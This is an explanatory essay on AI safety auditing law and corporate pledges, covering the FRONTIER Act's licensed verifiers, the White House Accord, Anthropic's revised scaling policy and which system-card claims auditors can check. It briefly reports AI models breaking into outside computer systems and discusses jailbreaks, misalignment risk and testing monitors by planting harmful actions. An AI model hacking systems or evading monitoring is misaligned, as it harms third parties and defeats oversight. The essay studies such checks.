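The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later. Its four outside expert advisers were the former White House officials Jason Goldman and Alondra Nelson and the professors Gillian Hadfield and Rob Reich. Its recommendations would require much of what SB 813 left voluntary. The state would set baseline safety standards, and developers would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random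 Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would also consider assigning auditors to developers, so that companies no longer chose their own. None of this is binding unless the legislature passes new laws, and its members could not introduce bills until 7 December.

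### Two signatures in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would have one auditor sign for compliance and another for adequacy. The compliance audit, in section 4(c) of the July 2026 U.S. House text, would cover any frontier developer that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It could therefore apply to a well-funded company with few sales, which the Illinois law would not cover.

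Section 4(c) closely follows the Illinois rules on competence, financial interests, payment and the contents of the report. The lead auditor again signs to certify the results. The bill expressly makes the developer's own framework the subject of the audit.

Section 5, on adequacy, applies only to the largest developers, which would have to retain an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan setting out its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep up with changes in the technology. Commerce could grant the licence only if it found the applicant independent of the AI industry and every element of its plan adequate.

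The IVO would have to judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. A more useful model could therefore be allowed more risk. Larkmoor's IVO might have to compare L4's help with vaccine research against a small, unknown chance of an epidemic, and another competent IVO could easily reach a different answer. Commerce would set minimum requirements for assessments, but each IVO would propose its own methods.

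In each assessment report, the IVO's lead partner, or an equivalent officer, would sign to certify that:

- the report is accurate and omits no material information;
- the IVO was qualified to do the assessment;
- the IVO has no conflicts of interest, as Commerce's regulations define them;
- the assessment complied with those regulations.

The promise about omissions addresses the weakness in perjury law that Samuel Bronston's case exposed. The partner's certification would be false if the report truthfully described five evaluations but left out a sixth that had been abandoned.

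None of these certifications is a statement that L4 is safe. The closest to one is the partner's separate opinion on whether the developer's response to the report is adequate.

### One assessment, step by step

Suppose Larkmoor has grown large enough for section 5 to apply, and its IVO assesses the framework behind L4.

1. **Access.** Larkmoor must promptly give the IVO the unredacted records, staff and systems that it reasonably needs. The IVO asks about the abandoned virologists' trial. Larkmoor can impose narrow confidentiality rules, but if it restricts access in any material way, the IVO must describe the restriction in its report.
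2. **Report.** On 1 June the IVO sends its signed report to Larkmoor and to Commerce at the same time. It finds that the framework neglects expert users and recommends restoring the trial.
3. **Reply.** By 15 June Larkmoor must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendation.
4. **Opinion.** The IVO then has seven days, so until 22 June at the latest, to give Larkmoor a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
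5. **Submission and publication.** By 1 July Larkmoor must send Commerce its own report, with the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report.

Larkmoor could reply that it had no plans to restore the trial. The IVO would presumably call that inadequate, and Commerce would see the opinion. But section 5 doesn't itself require Larkmoor to follow the IVO's advice. Commerce would decide by regulation when corrective action is required.

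The IVO must produce a report at least every six months. If it discovers in August that L4 is more capable than it had thought and that its earlier finding no longer holds, it has seven days to file a supplementary report. Commerce can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check whether someone else can reproduce the IVO's findings. If the IVO concludes that L4 poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend use of the model.

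OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in this area. It would probably override the Illinois audit requirement and prevent California from requiring audits. AB 1405 might survive because its duties fall on auditors.

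### What a false report would cost

If Larkmoor and its IVO both gave Commerce false information, the bill would treat them very differently.

| | False report by the developer | False report by the IVO |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | None specified | Knowledge |
| Civil fine | Up to $1 million, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately | None set in the bill |
| Licence | None needed | Commerce must revoke it if it finds that the IVO failed in its duties |
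| Criminal law | Section 1001, for a knowing lie to the federal government | The same |
| Lawsuits after a catastrophe | No immunity in the bill | Only for death or serious physical injury that the IVO's willful misconduct caused |

Suppose both reports repeated the false claim that Larkmoor had completed six evaluations, and both signers believed it. If the error was material, Larkmoor could owe a fine. The IVO would not have broken the ban on misrepresentation, because that ban covers only false statements made knowingly.

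An IVO that lost its licence could go out of business. Commerce would have to revoke the licence if the IVO's plan was materially misleading, its methods became obsolete or it lost its independence. Commerce would also have to revoke it if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

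The immunity from lawsuits covers all claims for loss when a catastrophic risk from an assessed model materialises, as long as the IVO had a licence at the time of the assessment. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury. If L4 helped someone shut down a power grid, businesses that lost billions of dollars could not sue the IVO, even if it had lied in its report.

Even then, the injured person or the family would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence in a federal court. The bill's definition of willful misconduct comes from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other treatments in public health emergencies. Under it, the IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. They also couldn't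 demand the IVO's internal documents, which might contain the proof, until the case had survived any motion to dismiss.

There is a reasonable case for some immunity, because the damage from a single catastrophe could exceed everything an IVO owns, and without protection few firms might apply for a licence. But the bill protects even an IVO that knowingly lied from claims by anyone who suffered only financial losses, which is more protection than that case requires. A cap on damages for honest mistakes would also have limited the IVO's liability.

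Unlike an IVO, the compliance auditor under section 4(c) needs no licence, so Commerce has none to revoke. The ban on knowing misrepresentation doesn't cover her either, because it applies only to IVOs. But she has no immunity, so a victim could at least try to sue her.

### Would paid auditors compete on leniency?

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, advocates IVOs. Under his proposal, as Scholl describes it in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the government would set standards for outcomes and license IVOs, and developers that chose to take part would receive some protection from liability. Freedman hopes this would "insulate the facts" about a model from political choices about what to do with it. Competition for clients is supposed to give IVOs a reason to improve the science of testing.

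Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, thinks IVOs would compete on leniency instead. His example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had government approval, as IVOs would. Banks bundled loans and paid the agencies to rate the bundles. If an analyst doubted that a bundle deserved the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. A strict agency would have lost business at once, while a lenient one faced penalties only years later, and those were never large enough to threaten its survival.

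In some markets, customers prevent this. Someone who buys a building doesn't want it to burn down, so she has a reason to prefer a strict inspector. Scholl argues that AI customers may care less, because many victims of a catastrophe would be people who had never used the model. Some customers might see a lenient IVO as a sign that the developer was focusing on useful features.

Evaluators already describe some of this pressure. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, CalMatters reports. Neither comment shows that an evaluator changed a finding, but both fit Scholl's account of the incentives.

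The safeguards in the texts address only part of his argument. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act prohibit payments that depend on the result, so Larkmoor couldn't pay a bonus for a good report, but it could still hire someone else the following year. The bill requires the IVO to send its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, which should make it harder for Larkmoor to hide a bad one. IVOs would also have to disclose their funding, and Congress's auditors would report every year on the IVOs' independence.

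Losing its licence is a more serious threat to an IVO than the $745,000 fine that Scholl cites for the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange. The threat also gives the IVO a reason to report problems, since it can keep its licence after a failure if it recommended an adequate fix beforehand. This incentive might be too strong and lead IVOs to pad their recommendations, much as Andreessen Horowitz predicted for certifications under SB 1047.

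However, Commerce could revoke a licence only after noticing a problem, and a lenient IVO might operate for years before a catastrophe exposed it. Officials might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three IVOs existed. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few.

Another remedy is to stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a similar arrangement for pollution auditors, with encouraging results. Scholl objects that assigning auditors at random would remove the competition meant to improve IVOs. But IVOs would still have to compete for licences, and under the FRONTIER Act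 they would lose their licences if their methods became obsolete. Governments could also directly fund research into better tests.

In a September letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators suggested that companies instead give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff and let those groups decide what they publish. If three groups had examined L4, one lenient report would carry less weight.

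## Can a pledge be false?

A pledge is false only if the speaker never meant to keep it. A company that makes a sincere pledge and then fails to keep it has broken the pledge, and in the United States it will often owe nothing for that. American courts rarely penalise companies for falling short of their stated values. A company can also usually withdraw a promise about its future conduct, though this is harder once the promise is part of a contract, an agreement with a regulator or a law.

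### Values, promises and conditions

Larkmoor's pledge about L4 had two sentences. "We believe that AI must protect life" is a statement of values, and it would be false only if Larkmoor's leaders didn't believe it. "Larkmoor will never release a model that gives serious help in making a biological weapon" is a promise of conduct, which nobody can call true or false yet. If Larkmoor releases such a model in 2028, it will have broken the promise, but that won't show that it lied in 2026, because it might have misjudged the model or changed its mind.

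A company's promise is easier to check when it contains a number. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be spent over four years. Anyone with access to the company's records could have checked whether the team received it. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to that share.

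A conditional promise applies only if something else happens first. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. OpenAI would itself decide whether a rival fitted that description, so it could avoid the promise without openly breaking it. Larkmoor could make a firmer one:

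> If novices with our next model complete at least 20 percent more steps of Protocol Y than novices with a search engine, we will stop training larger models until an outside reviewer confirms that our safeguards meet Standard Z.

An outsider could check both the condition and the response. Larkmoor could still withdraw the promise the day before the trial ended.

### Puffery and codes of conduct

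Most American court cases about corporate values come from shareholders who sue after a scandal lowers the share price. They have to point to a false or misleading statement that would have mattered to a reasonable investor. Companies often reply that the statement was "puffery", meaning talk so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it.

In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued a health insurer after the federal government barred it from enrolling new customers in some Medicare plans because of compliance failures. Cigna's code of ethics had stressed integrity and obedience to the law, and its annual reports had mentioned policies and procedures for complying with Medicare's rules. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim. It called the code's language "a textbook example of puffery" and found the statements about compliance too generic for investors to rely on.

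*Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017) concerned a chief executive, Mark Hurd, who had publicly promoted the company's ethics code and resigned after an investigation found that he had violated it. The appeals court in San Francisco held that the code was "inherently aspirational". The code described how employees should behave and didn't claim that they all did. The judges also worried that every violation of a code could otherwise become securities fraud, even though regulators effectively require listed companies to have a code.

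A developer might make the same argument about its safety framework, since SB 53 requires it to publish one. The argument would probably fail for a rule such as "we will run six biological evaluations before release". Such a rule is far more definite than a call for integrity, and the law requires a large developer to follow it.

Statements of values also lose some of their protection when a company supports them with factual claims. After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's claims to put safety first and its published injury rates. A federal judge in West Virginia allowed the case to go ahead. "Safety comes first at Larkmoor" is puffery, but if the company adds "which is why we have completed every biological test before every release", a court can compare that claim with the test records.

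### Promises that the speaker never meant to keep

Anyone who makes a promise implies that they intend to keep it, and this implied statement can be a lie. In *Wharf v. United International Holdings* (2001), a Hong Kong company had granted an American company an option to buy 10 percent of a cable television business. Internal documents suggested that the Hong Kong company had never intended to honour the option. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that selling an option with this secret intention was securities fraud.

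California law also treats a promise as fraud if the person making it never intended to keep it. But the state's supreme court held in *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985) that breaking a promise doesn't by itself prove this. Someone suing Larkmoor would need further evidence, such as a message from its chief executive just before the pledge saying, "Let's promise never, and look at it again when the next model is ready." They would also have to show that they had relied on the promise and lost something as a result, which most members of the public couldn't do.

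The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has an easier task because it doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the agency asks whether a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. In 2000 it sued Toysmart, a failing online toy shop that had promised never to share its customers' personal information and then put its customer list up for sale.

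In 2004 the FTC also objected to how Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, had changed a promise. The company had promised not to rent out customers' details without their consent, but it rented them out anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that the original promise was deceptive and that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information the company had already collected. A company can therefore change a promise more safely for future customers than for people who have already relied on it.

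The agency has also brought cases about AI products, but section 5 suits some AI pledges better than others. Larkmoor's promise not to train its models on customers' files would probably affect who bought L4. Its promise about biological weapons, however much it mattered to everyone else, might not influence many buyers.

### Musk v. OpenAI

The largest lawsuit so far over an AI developer's founding promises ended without a decision on whether the company had broken them. When OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, it said it aimed to benefit humanity without needing to make a financial return. Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, contributed $38 million. He sued in 2024, claiming that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, "stole a charity" by turning it into an ordinary business. He asked the court to remove both men and award more than $100 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, according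 to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026).

One of Musk's main claims was breach of charitable trust, which means using donated money for something other than its agreed purpose. The time limit was three years for that claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) notes that an antitrust question remained open at that point. Musk said he would appeal.

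The case shows how hard it can be to say when a company broke a pledge about its purpose. OpenAI changed over several years, and each step gave Musk some reason for suspicion. He argued that he understood the full change only in 2023, and told the court that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from having it stolen. OpenAI replied that he should have known much earlier, and presented evidence that in 2018 he had agreed the company would probably need a for-profit arm. A pledge with a date or a number would have left less room for this dispute.

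### The White House Accord, clause by clause

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge. It followed incidents in which models from several of these companies broke into outside computer systems. The accord is voluntary and sets no consequences for breaking it, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

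The accord's central commitment is to "four layers of controls and audits". The table uses the wording reproduced in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

| Clause | Kind of statement | What an auditor could check | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that builds trust | Value | Nothing | What "safely" means |
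| Layer 1: "robust internal controls" to monitor models during training and deployment, and to ensure that they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways | Promise | Whether the controls exist, when they ran and whether they covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; records of intrusions | How good a control must be to count as "robust" |
| Layer 2: an internal team to ensure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Promise | Who is on the team, what authority they have, and which problems they found and fixed | How quickly they must fix a problem, and whether they can stop a release |
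| Layer 3: an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended" | Promise | The contract, financial ties and the auditor's report | What makes an auditor independent, which tests to use, and who sees the report |
| Layer 4: an independent committee of the board to oversee the work and ensure that someone fixes any problems | Promise | The committee's members, minutes and follow-up | What "independent" means, and what the committee must do about a problem nobody can fix |
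| The companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices | Promise | Attendance, and any standards they produce | How often they meet and how strict the standards are |
| "Over time, it may make sense" to turn these steps into law | Opinion | Nothing | When, and whether the companies would support it |
| The companies are "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it | Promise | The four layers above | How long the commitment lasts |

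The last row matters because the wording elsewhere is weaker. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, points out that the document suggests companies "should" implement the four layers. That alone would be advice, but the closing sentence makes it a promise by the six signatories.

Most of the promises are that certain people and procedures will exist, which an auditor can check quite easily. The quality of the procedures is harder to check, because the standard is whether the controls are operating "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose Larkmoor had signed, and intended its monitoring software to examine 1 percent of L4's conversations. If the software did so, an auditor could report that it was operating as intended, even if 1 percent was far too little to catch someone working on a weapon. Kimberlee Weatherall,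 a law professor at the University of Sydney, made a similar criticism, telling the BBC that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety".

The clause on hacking is ambiguous, though it looks like a promise about results. If a signatory's model broke into another company's servers, critics could say that the signatory had failed to "ensure" that this wouldn't happen. The signatory could reply that it had promised only to implement controls for that purpose, and had done so. An auditor could establish how the model got out and still be unable to settle which reading is right.

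According to Business Standard, the accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. Two signatories could hire different firms to run different tests, and their reports might not be comparable. The planned meetings on standards could help, but they carry a legal risk. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

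### The dates agreed in December

The signatories met administration officials on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
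- **By 31 January 2027**, the companies will have minimum internal standards for those controls. They "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

These dates make the accord much easier to check. A signatory with no external auditor on 1 January will have broken a specific promise, and a journalist could check this by asking for the auditor's name. The board review is a weaker commitment, since a company that tried and failed to hold the meeting would have kept its promise.

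The companies can also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. According to *EUA*, a report on the same meeting in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, they stressed that standards for auditing internal safeguards still need work. They agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Until the forum or someone else produces those standards, the auditors may lack the suitable criteria an accountant would need before giving an opinion. The announced dates don't include one for the first audit report or for publishing any of the auditors' findings.

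### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. A constitution binds people partly because courts can enforce it, and no court can enforce the accord as it stands. It may still have some moral force, since six executives put their own names to it and would find it embarrassing to go back on their word. Descriptions of the accord varied, though. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stressed that it was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

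Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office and helps lead the administration's AI task force, has made the stronger claim that the companies' directors could be liable. Nothing in the accord creates that liability, so it would have to come from existing law. The most likely source is the duty of oversight that directors owe their company under the law of Delaware, where many large American businesses are incorporated.

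*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows how this might work. In 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people, and a shareholder sued the directors. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for managers to report to it on food safety. Delaware's supreme court let the suit proceed because a board that makes no effort to oversee its company's most important risk may be acting in bad faith.

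If an AI company signed the accord and its board then never set up the promised committee, a shareholder could make the same argument. The accord would also help to show that the company knew about the risk. Kupor's claim is therefore plausible for a board that does nothing, but much weaker for one that receives reports and makes poor decisions, because the shareholder has to prove bad faith and carelessness isn't enough. Any damages would usually go to the company, so the victims of an accident would gain nothing from such a suit.

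### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

In its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its models became dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards and those safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic replaced the framework on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

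Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that he didn't think it would help anyone if Anthropic stopped training.

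Anthropic had other reasons for changing the policy. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others that the danger was real. One company probably couldn't achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from the best-resourced government hackers. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped when it wrote the original policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires regular public reports on risk and a roadmap of safety goals that the company doesn't treat as binding.

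Critics replied that the promise was supposed to withstand competitive pressure. Anthropic had rivals in 2023 and could have foreseen that they might not stop. A promise to pause only when the company is well ahead constrains it much less than a promise to pause whenever its safeguards aren't ready. Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft, told Time that the change suggested that methods of assessing risk were falling behind the models' abilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

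Anthropic is probably right that pausing alone would achieve little if its competitors were equally capable and less careful. Its later conduct fits this argument, since according to Basu, Amodei was by September the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing development. But the critics are right that a promise is worth little if the company can drop it when it becomes hard to keep. People who had trusted Anthropic more than its rivals because of the 2023 promise had no way to hold the company to it.

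The revision doesn't make the original pledge false. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's leaders were insincere in 2023, and the policy was always conditional. The October 2024 version already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold without adequate protections, and every version allowed the board to approve changes. Anthropic also announced the revision and gave its reasons, so outsiders could see what it had withdrawn. Outsiders would have learned much less if the company had left the promise in place and quietly interpreted its own test results generously.

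### How a pledge becomes binding

A developer can give up some of its freedom to withdraw a promise, for example by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, and it came out in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models commit to write a safety framework, assess serious risks before release and report on them to the EU's AI Office.

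The code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires these developers to assess and reduce serious risks, and it lets them use the code to show that they comply. If Larkmoor signed the code and then ignored it, the company would lose its simplest proof of compliance, and the Commission could fine it for violating the act. Withdrawing its signature wouldn't help much, because the act's duties would still apply. Meta has the same duties and has to show by other means that it meets them.

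The act also lets the Commission turn a particular promise into an obligation. If the Commission finds a serious risk in L4, Larkmoor can offer to take certain measures, and the Commission can make that offer binding by formal decision. It can then fine Larkmoor if the company doesn't carry out the measures.

OpenAI made binding commitments to two American states when it restructured in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to oppose its plan to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. SFist reports that after months of negotiation, OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit foundation would stay in control. The terms the two offices announced also gave the foundation's safety committee the power to halt a model's release. On safety questions, the business's directors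 must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

These commitments resemble the founding promises that Musk tried to enforce, but they are stronger because they are recent and in writing, and because two attorneys general with authority over charities can go to court if OpenAI breaks them. Musk had donated $38 million, but an attorney general doesn't need to be a donor to sue. The public still depends on these officials to notice a breach and act on it, and OpenAI could ask a future attorney general to relax the terms.

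Contracts are more common. A public pledge usually isn't a contract, because nobody gives the company anything in exchange for it. But a hospital chain that buys access to L4 could write one of Larkmoor's promises into the purchase agreement, such as its promise to repeat its biological tests after every major update. If Larkmoor skipped a test, the chain could seek compensation for its losses without proving that Larkmoor had meant to deceive it. However, normally only the parties to the contract can enforce it, and they could agree to delete the promise without telling anyone.

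A law can bind developers to rules they wrote themselves, as SB 53 does with safety frameworks. But SB 53 wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, since developers can change their frameworks if they publish and justify the changes. The EU's code leaves developers less room to weaken their own rules, because the companies that sign it didn't write its commitments alone.

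## Which safety claims can an auditor check?

An auditor can usually check what a developer did and the results of its tests. Checking that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder, and no evidence can confirm that a company's values are the right ones. A system card can contain all of these claims within a page or two, so anyone told that an outsider "audited" the card needs to know which of them the audit covered.

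### Criteria and evidence

Accountants who give assurance on something other than past financial results usually follow an international standard called ISAE 3000. Before accepting the work, they must establish that there are suitable criteria for judging the claim and expect to be able to get the evidence they need.

ISAE 3000 has five tests for suitable criteria. Suppose Larkmoor wants assurance on its claim that L4 gives "no serious help" towards a biological weapon. It proposes the criterion that novices with L4 complete no more steps of a laboratory protocol than novices with a search engine.

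- Relevance: the criterion must help readers make their decisions. This one would help a regulator who worries about amateurs.
- Completeness: it must not omit factors that could change those decisions. Larkmoor's criterion ignores trained virologists, so it probably fails if the claim is about everyone.
- Reliability: different practitioners must get reasonably consistent results from it in similar circumstances. They could do so here if Larkmoor had fixed the protocol, the time limit and the rules for counting a step.
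- Neutrality: it must be free from bias. Larkmoor might have picked the protocol because L4 was bad at it.
- Understandability: the intended readers must be able to understand it.

Readers must also have access to the criteria. A claim can have clear criteria and still lack obtainable evidence. "Nobody has used L4 to plan an attack" is clear, but the evidence is in strangers' notebooks and hard drives. Conversely, Larkmoor may have kept every email and test result that led it to decide L4's risk is "acceptable", but unless it has defined "acceptable", an auditor has nothing to compare that evidence with.

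Safety claims fall into seven classes, listed here roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest:

1. Records of what the company did: "We ran six biological evaluations before release."
2. Reported test results: "Novices with L4 completed 31 percent of the steps."
3. The effectiveness of safeguards: "L4's filters stop people from getting help with weapons."
4. The absence of a capability: "L4 cannot design a new pathogen."
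5. Judgements that a risk is acceptable: "The remaining risk is low enough for release."
6. Forecasts: "L4 will not contribute to an attack."
7. Values: "We believe that AI must protect life."

Rewording a claim can make it easier to check. An auditor can check a test result, such as "L4's filters blocked 97 of the 100 attacks in Trial Y", far more easily than a claim that the filters are effective.

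### Five statements about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic published the system card for its model Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Five statements in the card's summary show how much the auditor's task can vary within one document.

Anthropic writes that it is deploying the model with "the same expanded biological safeguards" as two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This claim is about what the company did, and to check it an auditor would need read access to the filters' settings for all three models and to the log of changes. She could also send test requests from ordinary accounts to see whether the filters were running. Customers can reach the model through Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), so she would have to check each route. Organisations whose biological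 research the safeguards obstruct can apply to a verification programme, so she would also want a list of any exemptions. With this evidence she could give an unqualified opinion, with reasonable assurance, that the safeguards were the same on a given date, though the opinion would not cover whether they work.

The card's statement on hacking is a reported test result. Anthropic says the model "meets or exceeds the performance of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5" in every cyber evaluation the card reports. To check this, the auditor would need the original transcripts, the scoring code, identifiers for the exact model versions, and a list of all the runs, including any that staff discarded. She could then repeat a sample of the runs. The strongest opinion she could give would be reasonable assurance that the card reports the results accurately. Since the statement covers only the evaluations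 in the card, she should also ask which others the company began. A check limited to published results would have missed Larkmoor's abandoned trial with virologists.

Even an accurate score can depend on the scoring rule. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, it warned that the measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated certain runs. In such a case, an auditor can vouch for the score only together with the scoring rule, which the tester should choose before seeing the results.

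Anthropic says of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." This is a claim about what the company had found, though readers will probably take it as a claim that the safeguards are effective. An auditor could check it against the reports from Anthropic's own testers and from outsiders, using the company's definition of "critical". She could then give reasonable assurance that Anthropic held no such evidence on the date of the card. To say anything about the safeguards themselves, she would have to organise attacks on the model. The strongest honest finding might then be that ten skilled people with full access to the product had failed to find a critical jailbreak in four weeks.

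The statement about weapons is a claim that a capability is absent. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to new ones. Anthropic's main reason is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. An auditor would also have to examine the Mythos 5.1 assessment, because a mistake in it would affect the conclusion about Opus 5.5. She would need the complete results for both models, access to Opus 5.5 without its filters, a secure place to work and biologists to judge the answers. She could give reasonable assurance that Anthropic ran the tests it describes and that the known weaknesses persisted. But she could at most report that she had found nothing to contradict the broader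 claim that Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 capabilities.

Finally, Anthropic judges that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument for this judgement into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company would probably catch or limit certain kinds of harmful behaviour. An auditor could check some of the supporting evidence, for instance by planting harmful actions in the company's systems to see whether its monitoring catches them. But she has no scale for measuring "low", so the most she could usefully offer is an opinion on whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

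METR did this kind of review in May, when it assessed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of AI, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It had concerns about the sample size, the framing and how finely the questions distinguished between answers, and its own earlier research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. The February report also relied substantially on unpublished evidence, some of which METR had received through other work with the company. A review like this can show that a company hasn't adequately supported its claim, though it can't show whether the risk is high or low.

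Forecasts need a different kind of opinion. When accountants examine a company's profit forecast, they report whether anything has led them to think that the assumptions are unreasonable, and whether the company has calculated the forecast properly from them. They don't say whether the forecast will come true. If Larkmoor predicted that L4 would not contribute to an attack in 2027, an auditor could similarly examine its assumptions about who would use the model and how often the filters would fail.

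A statement of values gives an auditor even less to check. She could compare Larkmoor's conduct with its professed belief that AI must protect life, but she would be checking records of that conduct against a standard she had made up herself.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

If L4 writes a working protocol for making a dangerous toxin, one transcript is enough to show that it can. If it fails, there are many possible explanations, such as the wrong prompt, too little time or a missing tool.

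Repeated failures provide some evidence that the success rate is low. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and doesn't affect the others, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3/*n*. After 300 failures, a tester could say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate was no more than about 1 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, though, 10,000 attempts would produce about 100 successes.

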